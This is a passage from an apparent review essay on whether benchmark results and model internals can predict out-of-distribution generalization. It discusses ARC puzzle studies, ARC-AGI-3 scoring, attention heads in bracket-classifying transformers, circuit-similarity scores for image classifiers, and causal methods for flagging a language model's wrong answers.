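Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested how well success on one grid predicts success on others. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, with ten test grids for each rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If the model solves a randomly chosen grid from a randomly chosen puzzle, the chance that it also solves the other nine is 0.232/0.635, or about 37%.

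Heuristics would probably produce such inconsistency, but so would occasional mistakes by a model that had the right rule. If that model had a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid, it would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues have better evidence for incomplete rules in a small network they trained from scratch. With three examples of each rule, it solved 17.6% of the test grids. They suspected that it was learning shortcuts or partial rules, and that more examples would prevent this. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4% of the same grids, and the share of puzzles on which it got all ten grids right rose from 2% to 58.3%. The prediction was correct, although more training data usually helps for other reasons too.

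Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, instead varied what models had to do with the rule. The models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had to write the rule as a program, recognise grids that follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. On a public set of 400 puzzles, the share on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 points below its score on the ordinary task.

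Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. More tellingly, models often contradicted their own rule even when they had stated it correctly as a program, so stating the right rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

In the same study, GPT-5.4's results varied between runs, which limits how accurately anyone could forecast its individual failures. It passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Of the puzzles it failed in the first run, it passed about one in five in the second. Predictions based on a perfect explanation of the first run's failures would therefore have been wrong for many puzzles in the second, unless the explanation also covered the randomness.

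### Fresh problems and changed symbols

A model that relies on having seen a problem before, or on superficial features of how it is written, should score lower when the problem is new or those features change. Two studies of school mathematics made this kind of test well known. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K, a widely used public collection. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) uses templates to change the names and numbers in a problem or to add irrelevant clauses. According to Beger, Yi and Mitchell, it showed that models were brittle under small variations.

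A lower score on the new problems doesn't by itself confirm the diagnosis, because scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on both an old and a new set of 1,000 problems. Its two scores will differ by up to 2.6 points 95% of the time. Among twenty such models with independent errors, the largest drop will typically be about 2.5 points.

The fresh problems may also be harder. The models Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC, public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new puzzles. The models may have seen the old puzzles in training, but the new ones also differ in form. The answer to an old counting puzzle was often a small separate row or column, while the new ones usually require the model to draw the count onto the original grid. Beger, Yi and colleagues had found that models did best on counting, compared with people, and suggested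 that small answer grids made it easy. On the new puzzles, counting was among the worst concepts, with Qwen3.5-27B scoring 33%. The models were different, but this result is what one would expect from their explanation.

In principle, changing only the symbols avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Beger, Yi and colleagues noticed that o3 and the other models used the order of the colour digits in their rules. In a preliminary experiment on a later model, GPT-5.2, they replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&". They ran the experiment twice on two other sets of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2.

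| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.2's score fell in every run, so the diagnosis of o3 correctly predicted the direction of the change for one of its successors. The size of the drop again had to be measured. The researchers didn't collect GPT-5.2's rules, so the drop might come from numerical shortcuts, familiarity with the usual format, or symbols being harder for the model to process. Most of the successes also remained after the change. On ARC-AGI-1, the score with symbols was more than four-fifths of the score with digits.

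### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

Some diagnoses identify a missing ability instead of a heuristic. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. Before its release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) stated that the benchmark "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", including exploration, planning and memory. After early results on a preview of the games, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded that even systems good at static puzzles "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence".

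The first scores seemed to confirm this. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.50% among leading models, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, its report *Claude Opus 5* listed a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

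These percentages are not shares of games won. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player took compared with a human:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)².

A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1% for the level. A model that completed every level would score 0.5% if it took about 14 times as many actions as people, and 62.7% if it took about 1.26 times as many. A very low score can therefore come from failing nearly every level or from completing levels very inefficiently, and the two suggest different diagnoses.

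The diagnosis may well have been correct about the models available in March, but in less than six months it no longer held for their successors. Defenders could reply that the benchmark did require new capabilities and that the newer models have acquired them. That is possible, but the diagnosis did not include an estimate of how long models would lack those capabilities, which a forecaster needed to know. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had followed a similar course over a longer period. They stayed below 20% for about five years, until 2024, and a pre-release version of o3 then reached 76% to 88%.

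The September results also include a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day, with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context (the information a model has in view as it works). The 37-point difference can't be due to a new model or further training. A forecaster who attributed the missing 37% to Astra's way of reasoning would have been wrong once an operator changed the software around it.

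In a smaller example of the same effect, access to Python raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2% when Beger, Yi and colleagues gave it the ConceptARC puzzles as images. McCoy and colleagues likewise suggest that a component that runs code might free a language model from its bias towards probable text. If so, even the longest-lived of these forecasts would no longer hold once the model could decode a cipher by running a program instead of working it out in words.

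## Can a model's internals show which rule it will follow on new inputs?

Most studies that diagnosed heuristics in language models began with a guess about how one model, or one kind of training, works. A stricter test is to take many networks with the same score and check whether something inside each one, measured on familiar inputs, predicts how it will answer unfamiliar ones. Researchers have to make the prediction before seeing any labelled inputs from the target distribution. They have tried this with small networks that classify strings of brackets and larger ones that classify images.

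### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject bracket strings of up to 40 characters. Half of the training strings satisfied both the nesting rule and the counting rule, and the other half satisfied neither, so a network could classify them all correctly by learning either rule. The networks had one to three layers and also differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

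The researchers then ran each network on 1,000 strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, and 61 of those had a single layer. Two-layer networks mostly came close to the nesting rule, typically rejecting about 90% of the strings. Three-layer networks varied widely. Only three of the 270 networks rejected all 1,000 strings, so saying that a network follows the nesting rule is usually an approximation. Changing only the random seed could change a network's rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

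A dozen one-layer networks instead accepted a disputed string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule gets half of the familiar negative strings wrong, so the networks cannot have been relying on it for familiar strings, and no test on those strings would have revealed it.

To predict the rule, the researchers looked at how each head distributes its attention over the characters when the network reaches the end of a string. The nesting depth at a character is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A string breaks the nesting rule wherever its depth is negative. In `())((`, the depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, so only the third character is a violation. Suppose a head gives the five characters attention of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 separates the violation from the rest, so the head tracks depth on this string. It would also count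 if it gave the violation less attention than every other character. The researchers called a head depth-tracking (in the current version of the paper, "hierarchical") if it tracked depth on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other characters.

Both rules reject `())((`, but the counting rule uses only the totals to do so. A network that marks where the depth goes negative is therefore probably using a rule that depends on depth. The researchers expected networks with depth-tracking heads to follow the nesting rule on disputed strings. Among both two-layer and three-layer networks, those with such heads were more likely to follow it. None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

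A forecaster could have predicted some of these results from the training settings alone. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay followed the counting rule, and every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay learned nesting. Checking for depth-tracking heads adds information when the training settings don't determine the outcome. In each of those settings, the median network without such a head did no better on disputed strings than the 25th-percentile network with one. The absence of a depth-tracking head is less informative than its presence, because it is consistent with both the counting rule and the first-bracket heuristic.

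Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on sentences like "The unicorn that doesn't wait does move the dogs", where the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause. On familiar sentences, some networks had a head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. These networks strongly tended to move the correct verb on new sentences.

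But anyone who knows both candidate rules can more easily find out which one a network follows by writing a few dozen disputed strings and reading its answers. Looking at attention would be more useful where nobody can write such inputs, but a researcher who has never thought of the nesting rule wouldn't know to look for heads that track depth. The researchers also used a broader set of attention statistics to predict the rules of held-out networks. This takes less guesswork, but it requires other networks whose answers on disputed strings are already known. The researchers acknowledge that finding interpretable structure is harder when the possible generalizations are unknown.

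### A trace that is not a cause

The researchers tested whether depth-tracking heads predict the nesting rule because they carry it out. They used ablation, which means disabling a component to see what changes. They forced every head in a network to spread its attention evenly over all earlier characters, so that no head could track anything.

The result depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. In networks with this type, ablation lowered accuracy on disputed strings, as one would expect if the heads helped to implement nesting. A sign-matching head attends to violations only if the string's last character is itself a violation, and otherwise attends to characters that are not violations. Ablation raised accuracy in networks with this type, which is by far the more common, so these heads hindered the rule whose presence they predicted.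 Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

This finding concerns heads that the researchers sorted by their behaviour on disputed strings, but heads can change behaviour between familiar and new data. Of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% no longer did so reliably on disputed ones, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations. A forecaster would have to sort heads by their behaviour on familiar strings. When the researchers did this, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. The traces used to forecast the model's behaviour may therefore be causes of that behaviour more often than the main result suggests.

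The question-forming networks are a clearer case of heads that predict behavior without causing it, because ablating those heads left the networks' answers on new sentences essentially unchanged. This isn't conclusive, since other components may take over when a head is ablated.

Ablating heads on familiar data was a poor guide to which heads matter on new data. In the bracket networks, ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on disputed ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, perhaps partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to correlate strongly with anything. Tests on familiar strings alone would have made these heads seem unimportant. So when an account of a model's process passes or fails an intervention test on the source distribution, that result may not hold on the target distribution.

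Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern inside a network can be worth knowing because it predicts behaviour, whether or not it causes that behaviour. They call this position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe reality. They compare it to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to predict a patient's response, even though dyeing the hair would not change that response.

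Forecasting a model's behavior from a trace inside it means extrapolating from the models already examined, so the forecast works only if the new model resembles them. The 270 bracket networks shared one basic architecture, one training set and one learning rate. A network trained in another way might have the same heads without following the rule. Similarly, a line fitted to other image classifiers underestimated the accuracy of the CLIP models.

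The bracket study supports part of the argument for process-defined constructs, because internal differences distinguished networks with equal scores in advance. It gives less support to the claim that prediction requires knowing the process, because the researchers could predict the rule without knowing how the networks carry it out.

### Comparing circuits across kinds of picture

Image classifiers are a harder case because nobody can write down the rule they should follow. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a robust classifier uses much the same internal computation to recognise a dog in a photograph as in a painting. Its Circuit Alignment Score measures how similar a classifier's computations are across such different kinds of image.

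The researchers start with a network pretrained on ImageNet and freeze its weights. They insert small trainable modules at a few points and train these, along with a final classification layer, on labelled images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. They then extract a circuit for each class in each domain, such as one for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in paintings. They switch off the modules' units one at a time and measure how much the score for the correct class changes. In each layer they keep the units with the largest effect, and they link two units in successive layers if switching off the first changes the second.

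To compare two circuits, the researchers count the small branching patterns that both contain and convert the count into a similarity between 0 and 1. Write S_ij for the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. With c classes, the score is

CAS = (1/c) × Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) × Σ_{i≠j} S_ij.

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Suppose there are only two classes, dogs and horses. If the dog circuits in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, the horse circuits 0.6, and the two mixed pairs 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. The score falls when a class's circuit changes from one domain to the other or when the circuits for different classes become more alike. Across the classifiers tested on PACS, it averaged 0.62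 between paintings and photographs and 0.28 between photographs and sketches.

Banerjee and colleagues calculated the score for 48 classifiers on PACS, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularization (measures against overfitting). Each classifier was trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The score's rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.88, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. CKA, the best measure that compares the units' activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58.

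A more important rival than CKA is source accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which can be measured without looking inside the network. Its correlation with target accuracy was 0.73. If the measurements follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.58 mean that the predictors put about 85%, 77% and 70% of pairs of models in the right order. The practical gain can be smaller than these percentages suggest. When cartoons were the target, testing models in order of Circuit Alignment Score would have found the best one within five tries, while ranking by source accuracy would have taken seven.

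The size of the advantage also depends on how many units are kept per layer, which a forecaster would have to choose in advance. The researchers report the score with 30 units per layer on PACS, 60 on Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes) and 164 on DomainNet (345 classes). These numbers gave the highest correlation with target accuracy, so finding them requires knowing target accuracies. With only five units per layer, the correlation on PACS was 0.71, slightly below that of source accuracy. A moderately wrong choice did less harm. With 40 units per layer on DomainNet, the correlation was 0.70, still above the 0.62 of source accuracy.

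It is also unclear whether the score can distinguish models that differ only in their random seed, like the hundred copies of BERT. All 48 classifiers differed in architecture, training method or regularization, which a forecaster would normally know. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way mostly had low scores and low target accuracy, while those trained with a method that penalizes reliance on domain-specific features were high on both. The ranking also held among classifiers with the same training method, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, but these still differed in architecture and regularization. Banerjee and colleagues expect that distinguishing two models trained by the same method will require far more domains.

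### What data the score uses

The researchers ask whether one can predict performance "from a trained model's weights alone", and describe their score as an answer. The score needs no images or labels from the target domain, but it depends on more than the weights, because the researchers extract the circuits by running labelled images through the network. If sketches are the target, they use photographs, paintings and cartoons, compare the circuits for each of the three pairs of domains, and average the results. They acknowledge that the method takes more work than a weights-only one, since it also requires training the inserted modules on the source domains.

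The method needs several domains. With one, it can only compare the domain with itself, and the correlation with target accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Re-extracting circuits from different images of the same domain is still a useful check on noise. On PACS, these circuits differed by 0.096 on average, while circuits from different domains differed by 0.501, so most of the difference between domains did not come from the choice of images.

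In the theory, the score is an average over domains drawn at random from a population that includes the future targets. In the experiments, the training domains serve as that sample. The forecaster therefore has graded results from other distributions and access to the model's internals. An outcome method could use the same images by training on two domains and testing on the third, but the published comparison doesn't include such a test.

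### The assumption behind the ranking guarantee

Banerjee and colleagues present their score as a provably consistent predictor of robustness. What they prove directly is that a ranking based on enough sampled domains will match the ranking by average score over the whole population. Let m be the true gap between two models' average scores, and σ the standard deviation of that gap across domains. The chance that M randomly drawn domains put the models in the wrong order is at most

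σ² / (M × m²).

If m and σ are both 0.1, the bound is 33% for three domains and 3.3% for thirty. If σ is 0.2 instead, the bound for three domains exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. PACS and Office-Home provide three source domains, and DomainNet provides five.

This theorem does not cover accuracy. To link it to accuracy, the researchers assume that whenever one model has higher average accuracy than another over the population of domains, it also has a higher average Circuit Alignment Score. The guarantee about accuracy follows easily from this assumption, but whether the score ranks models by accuracy is most of what a forecaster wants to know. The researchers acknowledge that they have not proved the assumption, and they offer the experiments as evidence. Rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.88 on the three benchmarks suggest that it holds roughly. Some of the misordered pairs may be due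 to the small number of domains, but any others would be exceptions to the assumption, and sampling more domains would not correct them.

The theoretical support covers only models that are right on every input in every domain. The researchers argue that such a model must keep part of each class's circuit intact across domains and keep different classes' circuits distinct. Their proof requires that some images of each class could have come from either domain, which is hard to believe when the domains are photographs and sketches.

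A forecaster also needs stable circuits to mean accurate answers, and this can fail. If a misleading cue such as colour is equally reliable in every training domain, a model that follows it can use the same circuit for a given class in all of them. Comparing circuits across these domains then gives no more warning than comparing accuracies.

### When unlabelled target images are available

Someone who already has images from the target can also extract circuits from those. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this for vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. They propose two measures for use when the target images are unlabelled. Dependency Depth Bias is for choosing among models before deployment, and Circuit Shift Score is for monitoring a model's performance afterwards, as its inputs change.

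Peng and colleagues' measures correlated better with actual performance than predictors that use only a model's outputs, such as confidence scores and accuracy-on-the-line. The average improvement in correlation was 11.0% for choosing models and 45.3% for monitoring.

Banerjee and colleagues later included both measures in a comparison. The table gives rank correlations with target accuracy. The "agreement between models" method estimates accuracy from how often networks give the same answers.

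| Predictor | Data it needs | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Labelled source images | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled target images and several models | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Circuit Alignment Score, all models | Labelled images from several source domains | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Circuit Alignment Score, vision transformers | Labelled images from several source domains | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
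| Dependency Depth Bias, vision transformers | Unlabelled target images | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit Shift Score, vision transformers | Unlabelled target images and validation data from shifted distributions | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

All three circuit measures ranked models better than source accuracy did on every benchmark, though Dependency Depth Bias was only 0.01 ahead on DomainNet. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing measure, and the vision transformer rows cover a narrower group of models than the other rows.

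Circuit Shift Score did best on PACS, but it relies on validation data that already cover shifted conditions. On DomainNet it ranked models better than source accuracy did, but its estimates of their accuracy were off by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for source accuracy. Peng and colleagues designed it to evaluate one model under many shifts, so comparing different models may not be a fair test.

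## Can a model's internals show which answers will be wrong?

The circuit measures in *Inside-Out* rank whole classifiers or track one classifier's accuracy over time, but an operator who wants people to check doubtful answers needs to find them among one model's answers to many unlabelled target inputs. Confidence scores take almost no extra computation, so examining the model's internals is worthwhile only if it identifies wrong answers better than those scores do.

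### Transplanting a step of the algorithm

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts from algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed and tested in language models. One of them is for a price-range task, in which the model is given two bounds and an item's price and outputs whether the price lies between them. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. The result of each check is a causal variable, so changing it inside the model should affect the answer as it would in the algorithm.

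The next step is to locate these variables by interchange intervention. The researchers run the model on two inputs, A and B, copy part of its internal state from run B into run A, and let run A continue. If h_A and h_B are the states at the same place in the two runs, the altered state is

h = h_A + Π(h_B − h_A),

where Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies along certain directions. A search procedure adjusts those directions until the answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The share that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, the researchers located both checks at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 12.

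A forecaster can then apply the same swap to a new input. Suppose the old prompts used dollar signs, and the model answers yes to a new prompt, written with lira signs, about whether an item at 6 lira costs between 3 and 9 lira. If the model followed the algorithm, both checks came out true. The forecaster then takes a verified input, meaning one from the source distribution that the model answered correctly, such as an item at $12 with bounds of $5 and $10. The model answered no to this one because the upper-bound check came out false. Copying the result of that check from the lira run into the dollar run should change the no to a yes. If the answer stays no, the lira run probably did not compute the check in the usual way, so its answer is suspect.

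Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. They repeat it with k verified inputs and score the new answer by how often the transplant has the predicted effect:

score = (number of transplants with the predicted effect) / k.

The method needs no label for the new input. But it tests whether the model computed the variable in its usual form, and the value can still be wrong. If the model wrongly computed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and stored that result in the usual place, the transplant would work and the wrong answer would get a high score.

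Another method, value probing, uses less compute and skips the transplant. The researchers train a simple classifier on verified inputs to read the variable's value from the model's internal state. For a new input, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A state between "true" and "false" gets a low score.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues used four tasks besides the price task. The model had to find the name that occurs only once in a short story, say which country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they chose two shifts that don't change the right way to solve it.

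The table gives the AUC-ROC for the best of four versions of the confidence score, for an ordinary probe, and for counterfactual simulation. The probe is a classifier, trained on right and wrong answers, that uses the model's state at the end of the prompt to predict whether its answer will be right.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
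| Prices, lira signs | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Prices, typing errors | 96% to 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| Names, in Chinese | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Names, reworded prompt | 98% to 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| Cities, other language | 90% to 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities, other examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, other option labels | 65% to 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
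| MMLU, distracting option | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% to 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 97% to 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts. Its average AUC-ROC was 0.862, compared with 0.723 for the best single earlier method, a confidence score based on the first tokens of the answer. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement over earlier methods of 13.84%, which is about the difference between those two scores in percentage points.

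On dollar prices, the probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.955, better than the 0.907 of counterfactual simulation, but switching to lira signs cut the probe's score to 0.627. The model gets 9% of the lira questions wrong. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an operator who wants to catch 80% of these errors would have to check about 66% of all answers when ranking them by confidence, and about 30% when ranking them by counterfactual simulation.

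Confidence scores did best on the longer Harry Potter passages, where accuracy had hardly changed. However, the version that reached 0.931 there fell to 0.491 on the reworded prompt, no better than guessing. A forecaster without labels could not have known which result to expect.

Huang and colleagues chose ten shifts that lowered the model's accuracy, so the advantage of counterfactual simulation may be smaller on milder shifts. In another experiment, the prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy fell by only one point, and the best confidence score (0.933) did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.932). With examples from Suriname, which hurt accuracy most, the confidence score did worse (0.739), while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

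### A known algorithm already gives the answers

The price and name tasks have the same drawback as the rules that models stated for ConceptARC, which is that anyone who knows the algorithm can mark the answers directly. When the forecaster can't work out the right answers, the mechanism is usually less well known too.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, counterfactual simulation beats the best earlier method for each shift by an average of 14 points on the four price and name shifts, but by only 1.5 points on the other six. This comparison is harsh, since nobody knows in advance which earlier method will be best. Counterfactual simulation leads the ordinary probe used throughout by 7.6 points on those six shifts.

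For MMLU, the known mechanism covers only the multiple-choice format, not subject matter such as algebra or international law. The model selects a position in the list of options and then outputs the label at that position. Counterfactual simulation still does about as well as the other methods on MMLU, which is some evidence that partial knowledge can be enough, although confidence did slightly better on familiar questions (0.810 against 0.785).

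The transplant also requires k further runs of the model for each new answer, and someone has to locate the variable beforehand. Value probing avoids the extra runs, but it averaged about 0.745 over the ten shifts, barely above the best single confidence score.

### The same methods on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* to a task where the right answers are hard to obtain. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged, yes or no, whether each program was correct. The researchers wanted to predict which of these verdicts were wrong. They assumed only one causal variable, the model's internal assessment of the program, and made no claim about how the model arrives at it.

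They fitted each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on another. The table gives the average AUC-ROC.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
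| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). It did as well as counterfactual simulation, so the extra runs that simulation needs did not improve prediction. The choice of directions mattered, since six random directions in the same layer gave only 0.48 to 0.61. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one.

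Much of this predictive power comes from differences between programming problems rather than between programs written for the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, the scores of the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder fell to about 0.62 under language shift. An operator could use these predictors to decide which problems need real tests, but they would be little help in choosing among ten candidate solutions to one problem.

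The experiment also shows that a causal variable can control a model's answer without helping to predict whether that answer is right. Huang and colleagues had found that variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better on familiar inputs, until that accuracy came close to 100%. This suggested that the accuracy could be used to judge in advance whether a variable would be useful. In some layers of gpt-oss, however, reading the variable predicted errors no better than reading random directions did, even though swapping it controlled the verdict 91% to 95% of the time.

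### Sums in digits and in words

Locating a causal variable requires proposing an algorithm the model might use. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) don't need to propose one, because they check only whether a model uses the same units on a new kind of input as on a familiar one.

The study tested 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

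To find the circuit for a format, the researchers pair each problem x with a copy x′ in which the signs are reversed, such as 44 − 22. They record the model's answers to both and measure how strongly it prefers the first answer to the second. They rescale this preference, M, to be 1 on the original problem and 0 on the reversed one. The score of a unit with activation a is then

(a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂M/∂a,

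with the derivative taken on the reversed problem. It estimates how much of the preference would return if the model read x′ but this one unit behaved as it does on x. The calculation uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it needs no labels. The 1% of units with the highest average score make up the circuit for that format.

Circuit overlap compares the circuit for digits with the circuit for words:

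overlap = (units in both circuits) / (units in either circuit).

A problem's loading is the sum of its scores over all the units in the numeric circuit. A loading of 0.3 roughly means that those units account for 30% of the model's preference on that problem.

| Words in | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.145 | 0.75 |
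| Spanish | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the numeric circuit's units also belong to the English one. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate on words, but the sample is only 13 models, and the 95% interval around the English correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. The correlations also do not adjust for the large differences in model size.

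The results for single problems bear more directly on which answers will be wrong. In English, correct answers had significantly higher loading in 12 of the 13 models, and the median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38. For a model that gets 36% of the problems right, that corresponds to an AUC-ROC of about 0.73, if the loadings follow bell curves. The median correlations in Spanish and Italian were 0.32 and 0.29. De Varda and colleagues also tested whether the numeric circuit affects the answers by copying the activations of its units from x into a run on x′. When this restored more of the preference on a problem, the model was more likely to have solved that problem.

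The method depends on having a format that the model handles well. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers rebuilt the numeric circuit from 400 problems the model had got wrong. Loading on that circuit correlated with accuracy in the word format at only −0.05 to 0.11. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.38 with a circuit built from 1,600 correctly solved problems.

### Loading against entropy

A forecaster could instead look at answer entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens just before it answers. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. Like a confidence score, it comes from the output alone.

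De Varda and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B, along with another confidence measure and two probes trained on numeric problems. They fitted all five predictors together and divided the explained variation in correctness among them.

| Words in | Share explained by loading | Share explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

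Loading did at least as well as both probes, and it remained significant in all three languages after controlling for entropy, so it contains some information that the output does not. But entropy is the better choice for an operator who can use only one of the two. It explained nearly four times as much as loading did in Spanish, and it requires neither a reversed copy of each problem nor access to the model's internals.

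Loading is more useful for rejecting answers than for approving them. The model almost always gets a problem wrong when the problem barely engages the numeric circuit. Stronger engagement makes a correct answer more likely but far from certain, since the model may fail for other reasons.

How useful an internal sign of failure is depends on how often the model fails. For a model with the median accuracy, predicting failure on every Italian problem would be right 93% of the time, which leaves little to improve. In English, the same prediction would be wrong for more than a third of the problems, so a reliable sign of failure is more useful.

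### Undoing the shift

In most of these comparisons, the only output evidence was the probabilities from a single run. A forecaster who can run the model could also rewrite "forty-four plus twenty-two" in digits, run the model again and mark the first answer wrong if the two disagree. This check can fail only where the numeric answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answers about 97% of the numeric problems correctly, so the check would classify at least about 97% of the first answers correctly. Replacing lira signs with dollar signs would work the same way.

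More computation can also improve predictions based on a model's outputs. Campos and colleagues let gpt-oss reason before judging 498 programs, using about 1,100 tokens for each. The AUC-ROC of its yes probability as a predictor of correctness rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Without reasoning, the trained internal methods had reached 0.67 to 0.71 at predicting correctness after a change of language, although on a different sample.

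Rewriting the input works only if the forecaster knows what has changed, can reverse it, and knows that the model is reliable on the original form. New kinds of problems have no original form to return to, so looking inside the model would be most valuable there. The closest case here is a switch between two programming benchmarks, one with algorithmic puzzles and the other with practical tasks that use software libraries. Campos and colleagues used the puzzles to train predictors of Qwen3-Coder's wrong verdicts. On the practical tasks, these predictors scored 0.453 to 0.485, while plain confidence scored 0.552. In the opposite direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, against 0.669 for confidence. For gpt-oss, no method exceeded 0.61 in either direction.

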